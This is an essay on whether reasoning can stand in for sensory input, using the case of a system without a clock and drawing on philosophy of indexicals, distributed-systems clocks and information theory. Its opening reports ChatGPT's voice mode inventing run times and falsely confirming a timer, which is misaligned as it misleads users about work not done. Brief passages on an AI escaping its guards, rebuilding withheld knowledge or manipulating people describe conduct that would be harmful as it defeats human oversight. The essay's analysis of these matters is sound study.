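# Can intelligence replace sensory input? The example of a system without a clock

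## The question and the clock example

Philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) both ask whether intelligence can replace sensory input. They want to know how much a system could learn about the world by reasoning alone, or from very little information, if it lacked the senses and instruments that people normally rely on. A common example is a system without a clock, which may solve hard problems in mathematics but still be unable to tell the time, because nothing it has access to changes as the time changes. The same question comes up about larger matters, such as whether a machine could work out the laws of physics without first gathering a lot of data.

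The example reached a wide public in spring 2026 through a joke video on TikTok, which Spider's Web's *ChatGPT nie ogarnia zegarka* dates to late March. In it, a user known as Husk asked the voice mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to time him while he ran a mile. About five seconds later he said he was back. According to Business Report's *ChatGPT's Timer Limitation* (2026), ChatGPT gave him a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. Husk objected that it had felt closer to two seconds, and ChatGPT replied that the result was real.

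Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw the clip during an interview with Laurie Segall on the show Mostly Human. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, he called the fault a "known issue" and thought it would be "maybe another year" before such a thing worked well. He explained that the voice model lacked the tools to measure time, and promised that OpenAI would "add the intelligence into the voice models". These are two different diagnoses, a missing tool and missing intelligence, and most of the dispute about systems without clocks depends on distinguishing them.

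Husk then played Altman's remark to ChatGPT, which replied that some voice models might lack the ability to keep time but that it could. It then timed another mile at 7 minutes and 42 seconds, although Husk had declared the mile finished almost at once. For Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, a reporter asked ChatGPT for a ten-minute baking timer. ChatGPT confirmed that it had started one, but no alarm had sounded thirty minutes later.

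ChatGPT had no way to measure the run, but it also claimed that it had measured it. The lack of a clock explains only the failure to measure, since a person without a watch can simply say so. The invented times, 10:12 and 7:42, are both ordinary for an amateur runner, so they probably reflect what the model had learned about how long a mile takes. The clip does not support Business Report's conclusion that ChatGPT "was programmed to lie", because a program that produces likely-sounding replies would give the same answer without anyone having planned it.

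The model was also old. Willison (2026) notes that the voice mode then ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A stronger model might have responded that it had no timer, or inferred that nobody could run a mile in the time between two sentences, but it is much less clear that it could have distinguished five seconds from nine.

### Where the voice mode stands in late 2026

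OpenAI replaced the voice model well before Altman's year was up. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), dated July 8, presents a model that listens and speaks at the same time and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or call on a tool. Its predecessor had to wait for the user to stop talking before it could respond. OpenAI says the new design helps the model "maintain a better sense of time".

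The engineering makes this plausible. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that sound now flows into the model continuously and that the system has to deliver every frame, or short slice of audio, on schedule. Frames keep arriving during a silence, so the model could use them to judge how long a pause lasted. This would be a rough clock, because the connection can stretch the audio slightly when data arrive late and then speed it up again. In long conversations, the system also condenses the earlier exchange and hands over to a fresh copy of the model, so a running sense of elapsed time might be lost.

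It is unclear whether the new model can time a mile. OpenAI does not mention timers in the announcement, and the tests it reports there cover the feel of conversations, science questions, web search and telephone support. Later updates mostly gave the voice model access to other models and tools. From September 9, it could pass harder questions to GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), plugins followed on September 23 and a revised voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, on October 15. The notes list no timer among the additions from late September to the end of October.

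The help page for the feature, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, did not list one in mid-November either. It advises users to check answers to time-sensitive questions and explains that Voice uses the device's time zone to interpret words like "today". The older voice modes remain available until OpenAI retires them on December 11, 2026. So OpenAI has changed what reaches the model and what the model can call on, and has also made the model more capable. If a later version times a run correctly, that alone will not show which change was responsible.

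### The castaway, and some terms

A few months before Husk's video, in November 2025, the technology site The Verge compared a chatbot without a clock to a castaway with many books and no watch. The books may explain how a watch works and how long a fast runner needs for a mile, but none of them gives the current time. A more intelligent castaway would learn more from the books but still couldn't find the current time in them.

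A castaway on a real island, though, can look up from the books and find many things that vary with the time. The sun moves, the tide comes in, and hunger returns every few hours. Whether the example shows a hard limit on intelligence or only a poor choice of where to look depends on how much of the island the castaway can observe.

ChatGPT is built around a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Voice models extend this approach to sound. A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its answers depend on what it learned in training and on its context, which is the text available to it at that moment. Time can pass between messages without changing what it learned or its context.

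Asking whether intelligence could make up for a missing clock requires separating intelligence from the other things a capable system usually has. Raw intelligence here means the ability to draw correct conclusions from a fixed set of inputs, stored knowledge and tools. Suppose two systems with the same knowledge and tools receive the same photograph of a clock face, and only one reads it correctly. They differ in raw intelligence, because both had the information they needed. Gizmodo reports that most models struggle with pictures of clocks, which is a different weakness from having no clock to look at.

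Holding the rest fixed is somewhat artificial. In ordinary speech, a more intelligent machine also knows more and has better equipment, so "a smarter AI would know the time" may mean only that its makers would have given it a clock. Altman's promise to add "intelligence" can easily be read that way. But if every improvement counts as intelligence, it is trivially true that enough intelligence would supply the time.

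An input channel is any route by which the world can affect the system's state, whether or not anyone intended it as a sense. GPT-Live-1, the first version of the new voice model, accepts audio and text but not images or video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. The model therefore cannot see a clock on the wall, but it can receive the sound of a church bell striking twelve through the microphone. The computers that run the model have clocks, but the model can use them only if the software passes on their readings or if they affect its input in some other way.

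A clock reading is direct input about the time because its purpose is to show the time. A news story with a date on it is indirect input because its author wanted to report something else, but its contents still vary with the date.

Stored knowledge is information a system retains from earlier input. Most of a language model's stored knowledge comes from training, and the training data contain nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. OpenAI gives July 31, 2025 as the cutoff for GPT-Live-1. The model's training can teach it how clocks work, how long people take to run a mile, and the dates of many events, but not how long a run in 2026 took. A system that answers from memory with every sensor switched off still relies on data it received earlier.

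A tool is something outside the system's own reasoning that it can call on for a result, such as a stopwatch program. Only some tools provide new information about the world. A calculator returns only what already follows from its inputs, and the system could do the same sums itself given enough time. A stopwatch returns a reading that depends on what happened outside the system, so it opens an input channel. Giving a clockless system a calculator would speed up its reasoning about time but would not tell it the current time.

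The last term, empirical fact, means a fact that logic and mathematics do not settle, so learning it requires some contact with the world. For example, we can use arithmetic and knowledge of how a twelve-hour clock works to conclude that a clock showing three will show three again twelve hours later, but no amount of arithmetic can establish that it is three o'clock now.

### Three claims and two positions

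Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. People who discuss what it could find out often treat three claims of very different strength as one.

The no-input claim is that a superintelligence would work out the correct time without any contact with the world, even if it were sealed in a box with no clock, no dated memories and nothing else that varies with the hour. Few people would state the claim this directly, but anyone who says that a sufficiently intelligent system would just figure out the time, without saying from what, comes close to it.

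The little-input claim is that a superintelligence would need some input, but only a tiny amount. In its best-known version, a superintelligence arrives at general relativity, at least as a hypothesis, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. Because the claim is about how much input is enough, it can be true for one question and false for another. For example, a single glance through a window might be enough to tell whether it is day or night, but not to tell the time to the minute.

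The indirect-input claim is that a superintelligence without direct input about a fact could use something else that varies with that fact. For example, a system without a clock could treat a user's remark that he has just come back from lunch as evidence of the time. The system might still need a large amount of such evidence, gathered over weeks, to work out the time with any precision.

Someone can therefore accept the indirect-input claim and reject the other two. People usually go wrong by arguing for a weak claim and then concluding a strong one. For example, a story about a clever system that worked out the time from an unexpected clue supports the indirect-input claim but not the no-input claim, because the clue was input. It is just as easy to err in the other direction and conclude too much from a failure. Husk's video shows that one fairly old model, without a timer, made up its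 answers, but it gives very little evidence about what a far better reasoner could do with the same few seconds of sound.

One of the two main positions is that every system is bounded by its inputs. On this view, reasoning can only work with what a system already has, so it cannot supply a fact if nothing in the system depends on that fact. If the inside of a system would be exactly the same at noon and at midnight, it must give the same answer at both times, however much it reasons. To tell the time, it needs a clock or some other contact with things that change with the hour. Those who take this position tend to extend it to science and technology, where finding out how a material or a living cell behaves often means running an experiment and waiting for the result.

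The other position is that a superintelligence could infer such facts by other means. Its defenders can grant that a perfectly sealed system would not know the time, but they doubt that real systems are ever sealed like that. A system that answers questions receives text or sound from people who live in the world, and it also carries a vast store of earlier input. On this view, people greatly underestimate how much a superintelligence could infer from this material because they judge by what a human could extract from it. Information that seems to be missing may often be there already, though nobody has yet been clever enough to use it, and a missing sense would hold a system back less as its intelligence increased.

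The disagreement matters to people who study catastrophic risk, the risk of civilization-scale disasters, because it affects how fast an AI could gain dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a weapon or get past the people guarding the AI. If the AI must first run experiments and collect observations, the physical work slows it down and gives others a chance to notice. If it could work out most of what it needs from information it already has, much of that delay would disappear. The answer also affects whether limiting an AI's information limits its power. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or cut a system off from the internet and from tools, but these measures protect people only to the extent that the system cannot reconstruct the missing information.

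## What there is to know about time: order, duration, date and the present moment

Knowing the time can mean knowing the order in which events happened, how long something lasted, the date of an event, or which moment is the present. Each requires something different, and a system can know the order of events without knowing any of the other three. For example, ChatGPT correctly put the start of Husk's run before his return, but it had no information from which to work out how long he had been gone.

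### Order

Computers often have to establish the order of events without relying on clocks. This happens in distributed systems, which are groups of computers that exchange messages with a noticeable delay. The computers' clocks never agree perfectly, so if each computer went by its own clock, a message could appear to arrive before it was sent.

Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines "happened before" without using clocks. One event happened before another if both occurred on the same machine in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second its arrival, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. If no chain connects two events, neither happened before the other in this sense.

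Each machine keeps a counter, called a logical clock, to put numbers on this order. Under the rules in Temple University's *CIS 307* course notes, every counter starts at 0. Before sending a message, a machine adds 1 to its counter and attaches the new number. A machine that receives a message sets its counter to one more than the larger of the attached number and its own count.

Suppose machine A sends a message to machine B, B replies, and A acknowledges the reply. A raises its counter to 1 and sends the first message with that number. B's counter is still at 0, so B takes the 1 from the message, adds 1, and moves to 2. It then sends its reply with the number 3. A, which was at 1, receives the 3 and moves to 4. It sends the third message with the number 5, and B moves to 6 on receiving it. The six events, three sends and three receipts, are now numbered 1 to 6 in the order they happened.

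These numbers contain no durations. They would be the same whether the whole exchange took a thousandth of a second or B waited a year before replying, because B's counter goes from 2 to 3 in either case. Lamport told the mathematics magazine Plus that logical clocks are "just counters". A program given only the six numbers, however intelligent, could not work out whether B had waited a year.

Even the order of events can be incomplete. Suppose machine A sends machine B two messages, numbered 1 and 2, and B sends one before either arrives. B's message is also numbered 1. That is lower than the number on A's second message, but B may still have sent its message later, because no message between the machines establishes which was sent first. Lamport gives a method for arranging all events in a single list, so that every machine puts requests in the same order. For events like these two, the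 order depends on the rule the machines follow and may not match what an outside observer with a watch would have seen.

### Duration and date

Lamport points out that a system must contain real clocks if it has to meet requirements stated in seconds or hours. A clock is a process that runs at a known rate. We can hold a ruler against both ends of a plank at once, but the start of an hour is gone by the time its end arrives. This puzzled Augustine, and *Metrical Time*, an essay on the problem, mentions the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's complaint that the comparison with length is a false analogy. In practice, people measure a process by running a second one alongside it and seeing how far the second one gets.

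A candle can serve as the second process. If we know that it burns down 2 to 2.5 centimetres an hour, and it has lost 5 centimetres, then it has been burning for between two and two and a half hours. Without the rate, we couldn't convert the 5 centimetres into hours. Lamport's counters would also measure durations if we knew that a message arrived exactly once a second.

The rate at which a candle burns is stored knowledge, which somebody once learned by comparing candles with another clock. The rate must also be the same this time, and a draught can make a candle burn faster. Computer clocks have the same weakness, and Rutgers University's *The Limits of Physical Time* notes that they drift and jump. The process must also keep running for the whole interval, because a one-hour hourglass that has run out shows only that at least an hour has passed.

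A date also requires a reference point. Consider a prisoner who scratches a mark on the wall every morning, starting the day after he arrives. When he makes the fortieth mark, he knows he has been there for forty days. If he also knows he arrived on March 1, he can work out that it is April 10. If his captors brought him in unconscious and never told him the date, he can still work out the duration from the marks, but not the date. If he forgets to make a mark one morning, his count will be one day short from then on, unless something else corrects it.

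We can also know the date of an event without knowing today's date. The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, and this is as true in 2026 as it was in 1900, so the castaway could not find today's date in his books.

### The present moment

The philosopher John Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, imagines a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon, he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up and goes. His beliefs must have changed. He had believed all morning that the meeting starts at noon, and now he also believes that it starts now.

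In a later version by Perry, a committee member, Jane, glances at her watch and sees that noon is seconds away. She hurries off, telling her colleague that the meeting starts "now". She had already said that it started at noon, and "noon" and "now" refer to the same time. But only "now" explains why she is leaving, and she could use it because she had looked at her watch.

Words like "now", "here" and "I" are indexicals, meaning that their reference depends on who uses them, when and where. An indexical fact, such as that it is now noon, is about where one is in the world rather than what the world contains. Perry describes two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They would mark the same sentences in the book as true, so their disagreement is not about anything in it.

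Perry does not think that this requires a special class of private facts. He holds that the professor believes throughout that the meeting starts at noon, but passes through different states of mind, which he would express as "it will begin", "it is beginning" and "it has begun". Each leads to a different action. If someone does not notice that time has passed, their state of mind stays the same and the beliefs become false. Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years, may have made no error of reasoning, but he wakes up in the state of mind in which he fell asleep and still believes that he is a young man.

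The professor and the campers might simply know too little. David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, removes this possibility by imagining two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

Lewis thinks of ordinary learning as ruling out possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. Someone who learns that a certain glue dissolves in acetone rules out every world where it does not. The gods have ruled out all worlds but their own, so they have no more facts of this kind to learn, but each would know more if he found out whether he was the one on the tallest mountain. Lewis concludes that some knowledge consists in locating oneself within a world. He does not count it as a defect in an encyclopedia that it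 cannot tell its readers where they are or what time it is.

The logician Arthur Prior, in *Thank Goodness That's Over* (1959), had already found the same gap in the way people talk about relief. When something unpleasant ends, we say "Thank goodness that's over". Prior argues that this can't mean that we are thankful that the thing ended on, say, Friday, June 15, 1954, even if we say it on that day. Nor are we thankful that it ended at the same time as our own remark. "Why should anyone thank goodness for that?", he asks. He adds that half the time he has forgotten the date and has to look it up to write a cheque, but can still say that something is over and be perfectly clear. (June 15, 1954 was in fact a Tuesday.)

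Prior's example also shows that a person can know that something is over now without knowing the date. The present moment is therefore not simply the last and hardest thing to know after order, duration and date.

### A knower that never changes

In 1966, Norman Kretzmann used knowledge of the time to argue against a traditional idea of God. Gel and Flynn (2025) set out his reasoning in *Revisiting Kretzmann's Argument that an Immutable God Can't Know Mutable Reality*. A perfect being never changes and knows everything, so it always knows what time it is. But to know this, the being has to change, because at 8:15 it must believe that the time is 8:15, and a minute later that the time is 8:16. A perfect being would therefore have to change and not change, so no such being exists.

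Kretzmann himself later thought that the argument failed, and Gel and Flynn agree. They question whether a change of belief has to be a change inside the believer. Some philosophers hold that the content of a belief depends partly on what caused it. If someone had always encountered flies instead of mosquitoes, the same brain state that is now a belief about mosquitoes would be a belief about flies. God's belief about the time might likewise change just because the time changes, while God stays the same.

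This may or may not rescue God's knowledge, but it would not help a machine, which cannot give different answers at 8:15 and 8:16 unless something inside it changes. A belief that changed without any change inside the professor could not make him get up from his chair. Gel and Flynn suggest that theists could apply their proposal to God alone, in which case Kretzmann's point about change would still apply to every other knower.

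Hector-Neri Castañeda replied to Kretzmann in 1967 that one can know in advance exactly what other people will later express with the word "now". Smith (1991) quotes Castañeda's main example in *Castañeda's Quasi-Indicators and the Tensed Theory of Time*. In this example, the Chrysler Building is 1,046 feet tall, and a workman is going to add a 40-foot antenna. Kretzmann knows beforehand that when the antenna is added, the workman will know that the building is then 1,086 feet tall.

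Castañeda adds the seemingly harmless principle that anyone who knows that another person knows something also knows it. By this principle, Kretzmann already knows what the workman will express by saying "Now the Chrysler Building is 1,086 feet tall", because he knows that the workman knows it. His knowledge therefore does not have to change when the antenna goes up.

Smith objects that the knowledge Kretzmann describes contains nothing about which time is present. He uses a case from the philosopher Patrick Grim. It is 10:00, and Grim knows that his meeting is starting now. Another person, McQ, knows that at 10:00 Grim knows that the meeting is starting then. McQ could know this and still miss the start, because he may not know that it is 10:00.

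I think Smith's objection succeeds, and it does so without his further view that being present is a special property of one moment.

The word "then" only refers back to a date given earlier in the sentence, while "now" places the speaker at that date. Similarly, Lewis's god on the tallest mountain knows the fact that his words "I am on the tallest mountain" would express, but he does not know that those words express it, because for all he knows he is the other god. Castañeda's reply therefore shows that a being could know the whole history of the building without changing, but not that it could know which point in that history it had reached.

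### From a complete history to the time

These cases support a general argument that complete knowledge of history does not entail that it is now noon:

1. A complete history describes what happens at every moment, past and future, using dates and never words like "now" or "yesterday".
2. Such a history is equally true whenever anyone consults it.
3. "It is now noon" is true at noon and false at midnight.
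4. A set of statements entails a further statement only if the further statement is true whenever the whole set is true.
5. At midnight, the history is true and "it is now noon" is false, so the history does not entail that it is now noon.

The argument does not depend on how intelligent the reader of the history is. Intelligence helps a reader work out what follows from the history, including consequences that no human would notice, but "it is now noon" does not follow from it.

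People who think, like Prior, that tense is a real feature of the world will probably reject the first premise, because they think a history that leaves out which moment is present is incomplete. But if we add an entry stating that it is now noon, the entry will be wrong a minute later, and correcting it requires a clock or something that does the same job.

Others hold that there are no tensed facts. The philosopher William Lane Craig explains that they can say a timeless God who knows all the tenseless facts knows everything there is to know. This changes what counts as omniscience, but a professor with the same knowledge would still be sitting in his office at noon, because he wouldn't know that it was time to leave.

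In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever challenge the argument differently, by denying that indexicals have any special role in thought or action. On their view, Perry's examples illustrate the much more general fact that a person can know a thing under one name and not under another. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. The professor is in a similar position with "noon" and "now". Cappelen and Dever also argue that a belief without any "I" or "now" in it can be enough to explain why somebody acts.

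The comparison fits the professor fairly well but the gods less well. A complete history would include the fact that Clark Kent is Superman, so Lois Lane could look it up. But a god could not learn from such a history which of the two gods he is. A defender of Cappelen and Dever would have to find some other fact that the gods are missing, or deny that Lewis has described a possible situation.

Whether a system needs a clock, though, depends little on who is right. An alarm clock set for noon rings at noon, and it presumably has no thoughts containing the word "now". This supports Cappelen and Dever's claim that action can do without indexical thoughts. But the alarm rings on time only because something inside it changes as the time changes, and it would still need that mechanism even if their theory removed "now" from our account of belief.

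### Finding the present by matching

A being with a complete history might still seem able to find its own place in it. Lewis discusses another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, and he still does not know who or where he is. But he can also look around, and if he learns from the books that exactly one person ever sees what he is now seeing, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens in aisle five on floor six, he knows who and where he is.

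The same method works for time. If the being's present evidence occurs at exactly one moment in the history, that moment is now. The evidence need not come from a clock. The exact pattern of raindrops on a window can be better evidence than a clock face, because the pattern might occur only once in all of history, while the clock shows three o'clock twice a day. Lamport's counters would also help. If the history shows that machine A's counter stood at 5 only between 11:58 and 12:03, then a current reading of 5 means the present is within a few minutes of noon.

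This is a point in favour of those who expect a superintelligence to manage without a clock. With enough knowledge of history, it could work out the time from almost any scrap of evidence, but it would still need that scrap. Lewis points out that Lingens finds his location by combining the books with what he himself is seeing, which is already knowledge about his own place in the world. Matching can turn a little knowledge of this kind into a lot, but it needs some to begin with.

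Matching fails when two moments look the same from inside. Lewis imagines an insomniac who lies awake through the night of February 13, 1978, without keeping track of the time, while his state of mind hardly changes. At 3:49 a.m., he knows which night it is, but he cannot tell 3:49 from any other minute at which he felt the same. If he had counted his breaths from midnight, the count would have been different each minute, and he could have found the time by looking up the count in a complete history.

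Lewis suggests that the two gods might see every part of their world equally well, so that neither can tell which mountain he is looking from. Lingens can work out where he is because he sees only a few shelves and can match that view to what he knows about the library. A god who sees everything from everywhere has no such limited view to match, so more information about the world would not help him.

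Even unique evidence can mislead someone who is wrong about how old it is. In a case that Smith adapts from Grim, Grim watches the start of a meeting on a screen at 10:00. The pictures are live, but he thinks they were recorded earlier. He knows that the meeting is starting at the time shown on the screen, but wrongly believes that it is not starting now. A system could just as easily make the opposite error. If it received Tuesday's street noise on Friday, it could match the noise perfectly to Tuesday and wrongly conclude that today is Tuesday. To work out the present time by matching, the knower therefore also has to know how long the evidence took to arrive.

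No actual system has a complete history, and the missing part usually includes the present. The castaway's books end with the year they were printed, so they contain no description of this morning's sky to match with what he sees. He has to work forward from what he has read about tides and seasons, which requires estimating how long ago the books were printed.

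## Why reasoning cannot supply a missing input, and where it can replace data

Lewis's amnesiac needed a look at the shelves to find himself in the library, and the castaway needs this morning's sky. A general argument shows that every system needs something of this kind, however well it reasons:

1. The time is an empirical fact, so logic and mathematics do not settle it.
2. A system's output depends only on its starting state, its inputs and its internal randomness.
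3. If none of these varies with the time, the output does not vary with the time either.
4. So no reasoning inside such a system can reveal the time.

Reasoning is not on the list in the second premise because it is the process that turns the starting state and the inputs into the output. A sealed system can still be right by luck, but its answer gives no information about the time. A system that always answers 3:42 p.m. is right for one minute a day, and one that picks a minute at random is right about once in 1,440 tries.

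### Objections to the premises

The first premise explains why it is a failing to report the same time at noon and at midnight. A sealed system can correctly give 7,919 as the thousandth prime number at any hour, but if it always gives the same answer when asked the time, it will be wrong for most of the day.

The time cannot be derived like the primes, even by a mind powerful enough to calculate the whole history of the world from its laws. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes Laplace's classic description of such a mind from 1814, a vast intelligence for which "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace supplies this intelligence with all the forces of nature and the situation of every object at one instant, which is far more input than any real system has ever had. Even if someone could derive the history from logic alone, it would not contain the indexical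 fact of which moment is now.

In the second premise, inputs include unintended physical effects on a computer, such as the room warming up in the afternoon, the supply voltage dropping in the evening, or a cosmic ray occasionally flipping a bit. Some sources of randomness are inputs too. A lump of radioactive material produces random clicks that become rarer as it decays, so a system that uses them has a slow clock. Defining input this broadly makes the premise close to true by definition, but the premise still rules out getting new information from outside just by thinking harder.

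Computer scientists use a formal version of the second and third premises. Lundelius (1984), in *Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System*, a master's thesis at MIT, describes each machine by a rule that takes its present state, the message it has just received and its clock reading, and returns its next state and the messages it sends. She then proves that, however clever the rule is, if we shift all of a machine's steps in time, along with its clock readings, every machine still goes through the same states and sends the same messages. So a machine whose clock is two hours slow and whose messages all arrive two hours late behaves just like one whose clock is right and whose messages arrive on time.

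The third premise is hard to deny as stated, but real systems rarely satisfy its condition. Running a program takes time, so a computer that counts its own steps has an internal quantity that varies with time, even in a sealed box. If it has a record of when it started and how many steps it takes per second, it can calculate the time, at least for a while. An error of one second a day would add up to a minute after two months. Most real systems also have some indirect input, like the castaway's hunger or the user's remark about lunch.

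This is a serious objection to using the argument to show that an actual machine cannot tell the time. The argument only shows that the machine's ability to tell the time must come from something in it that varies with the time. To find out how well the machine could do, we have to know how closely that thing is related to the time.

### The clock in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. A quantity with N equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ N bits. A day has 1,440 minutes, so someone who has no idea which minute it is lacks log₂ 1,440 ≈ 10.5 bits of information. Eleven well-chosen yes-or-no questions would therefore always be enough to find the minute, but ten would not.

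Let T be the time and X everything the system has to go on. The mutual information between them is the amount by which X reduces the uncertainty about T. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, writes it as

I(T;X) = H(T) − H(T|X),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know X. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that mutual information is never negative and is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent. A sealed system in which nothing varies with the time therefore has 0 bits about it.

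A sensor that only tells day from night has two possible readings, so it provides at most 1 bit. If daylight lasts from six to six, a reading of "light" leaves 720 possible minutes instead of 1,440, a gain of exactly 1 bit. In summer, with sixteen hours of daylight, the average gain falls to 0.92 bits. A reading of "dark" then leaves only 480 minutes, a gain of about 1.6 bits, but the more common reading of "light" gains only about 0.6.

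An ordinary twelve-hour clock face leaves two possible minutes, one in the morning and one in the afternoon or evening. The light sensor can decide between them, because times twelve hours apart always fall on different sides of six o'clock. For a day with twelve hours of light, the figures are:

| What the system has | Bits about the minute | Best chance of naming the right minute |
|---|---|---|
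| Nothing that varies with the time | 0 | 1 in 1,440 |
| One reading of the light sensor | 1 | 1 in 720 |
| Twelve-hour clock | 9.5 | 1 in 2 |
| Both | 10.5 | certain |

A superintelligence with only the first or second of these would name the right minute no more often than the table allows. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. If T affects X, and the system computes its answer Y from X, then

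I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;X).

The answer cannot contain more information about the time than the input did. Tulsiani's proof takes three short steps:

1. Since Y comes from X alone, someone who already knows X learns nothing further about T from Y. So H(T|X) = H(T|X,Y).
2. Forgetting something never reduces our uncertainty on average. So H(T|X,Y) ≤ H(T|Y).
3. Together these give H(T|X) ≤ H(T|Y). Subtracting both sides from H(T) gives I(T;X) ≥ I(T;Y).

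The proof still holds if the system uses random numbers in its computation, as long as they are independent of the time. It also makes no assumption about how the system gets from X to Y, so it covers Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that would need unlimited computing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist behind the example of the falling apple, accepts a limit of this sort. Xie sums up the theorem in *Information Theory* as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

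The two sides can also be equal. A system that reduces a photograph of a clock, which may consist of millions of numbers, to the words "3:42" loses nothing that matters for telling the time. If it misreads half of such photographs, it loses much of that information. The input limits how much information a system can extract, and raw intelligence determines how close the system gets to that limit.

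A second result, Fano's inequality, gives a minimum error rate for a given number of missing bits. With 1,440 equally likely minutes and an average of 1 bit of information about the current one, no method can name the right minute more than about 16 percent of the time. This limit is far higher than the light sensor's 1 in 720 because it covers every way of receiving one bit. For example, a system that saw an accurate clock on one day in eleven, and nothing on the others, would also receive just under 1 bit on average, but it would name the exact minute on the days it saw the clock.

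People can easily misuse the inequality by leaving stored knowledge out of X. Suppose a lamp is either red or green. Red means day on some islands and night on others, with equal probability. The lamp alone gives the castaway 0 bits about whether it is day, and so does a note in his pocket with the code for his island. Together they tell him whether it is day, which is 1 bit. Tulsiani gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which two quantities are independent until we learn a third. An input that looks useless may therefore be informative to a system with the right background knowledge, and defenders of superintelligence can fairly point out that a superintelligent system would know a lot. But the system must still get that knowledge from somewhere, and it still needs the input, as the castaway needs to see the lamp.

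### Two clocks and an uncertain delay

A system can have plenty of input about the time and still face a limit that intelligence does not remove. One example, from the same thesis by Lundelius, which Nancy Lynch supervised, is a group of computers that try to synchronize their clocks by exchanging messages without knowing exactly how long each message takes.

Suppose every message between machines A and B takes between 100 and 200 milliseconds. A sends a message when its clock shows noon. When the message arrives, B's clock shows 150 milliseconds past noon. B replies at once, and A's clock shows 300 milliseconds past noon when the reply arrives.

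The message may have taken 100 milliseconds and the reply 200. A's clock then showed 100 milliseconds past noon when the message arrived, so B's clock is 50 milliseconds ahead. If the message instead took 200 milliseconds and the reply 100, B's clock is 50 milliseconds behind. Both machines have the same records in the two cases, so they must make the same correction. But the correction needed differs by 100 milliseconds between the cases, so any correction they choose will be wrong by at least 50 milliseconds in one of them.

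Sending more messages does not solve this problem, because every message from machine A to machine B might take 100 milliseconds and every message back might take 200. If every step of machine A, including the ticks of its clock, happened 100 milliseconds earlier, the two delays would be swapped, but nothing that either machine can record would change.

For n machines whose delays vary over a range of ε, no method can guarantee that the clocks will agree more closely than ε(1 − 1/n). With two machines and a range of 100 milliseconds, this gives the 50 milliseconds of the example, and with ten machines it gives 90. (Lundelius measures the uncertainty on either side of a typical delay, so her formula is 2ε(1 − 1/n).)

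She proves this under very favourable assumptions. The clocks run at a perfect rate, no machine fails, and computation takes no time. A cleverer machine would therefore do no better, and a simple procedure already reaches the limit. Each machine sends its clock reading to the others, which assume that the message took the middle value of the possible delays, here 150 milliseconds. Each machine then estimates how far the other clocks differ from its own and adjusts its clock by the average difference, counting its own as zero.

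The theorem limits what a system can guarantee, but a system can often do better in practice. Cristian's *Probabilistic clock synchronization* describes a method that reads a distant clock with a probability as close to one as desired and reveals how precise each successful reading was. For example, if one exchange between A and B takes only 210 milliseconds in total, and neither message can take less than 100, then neither took more than 110, and the two clocks can agree to within 5 milliseconds. The machines can keep trying until they have an exchange this quick, though on a bad network one may never come. The improvement comes from further measurements, so the limit still applies to the original exchange.

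Even perfect agreement between the machines' clocks would not establish the correct time. If every clock in the network were two hours slow, their readings would match, and no message between the machines would reveal the mistake.

### Prediction and causes

A system might need fewer measurements if it can predict the present from the past. The castaway could not predict the weather this way, but he could predict the tides if he had tables for the right years and had kept count of the days, because the motions of the Earth and the Moon are very regular.

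Weather is chaotic, which means that small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson, writing for the research group AI Impacts, report that simulations of the atmosphere are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Nobody can start a simulation from the exact state of the atmosphere, because every instrument has finite precision and quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

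Better measurements extend forecasts surprisingly little. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the present twice as precisely then adds one day of useful forecasts. Instruments a thousand times more precise add about ten days, and instruments a million times more precise add about twenty. More intelligence can improve the simulation and get more out of the measurements, but it cannot recover details that the measurements never captured.

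This limit applies to particular outcomes more than to general patterns. We can't say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but we can be fairly sure that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could find patterns that people have missed in chaotic systems, although in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

They also suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This is less convincing, partly because they regard it as an open question how much chaos in the brain affects what people do. Also, someone trying to persuade another person does not have to predict the whole conversation. Watching how the person reacts and adjusting what to say next replaces one long prediction with many short ones, each based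 on new input.

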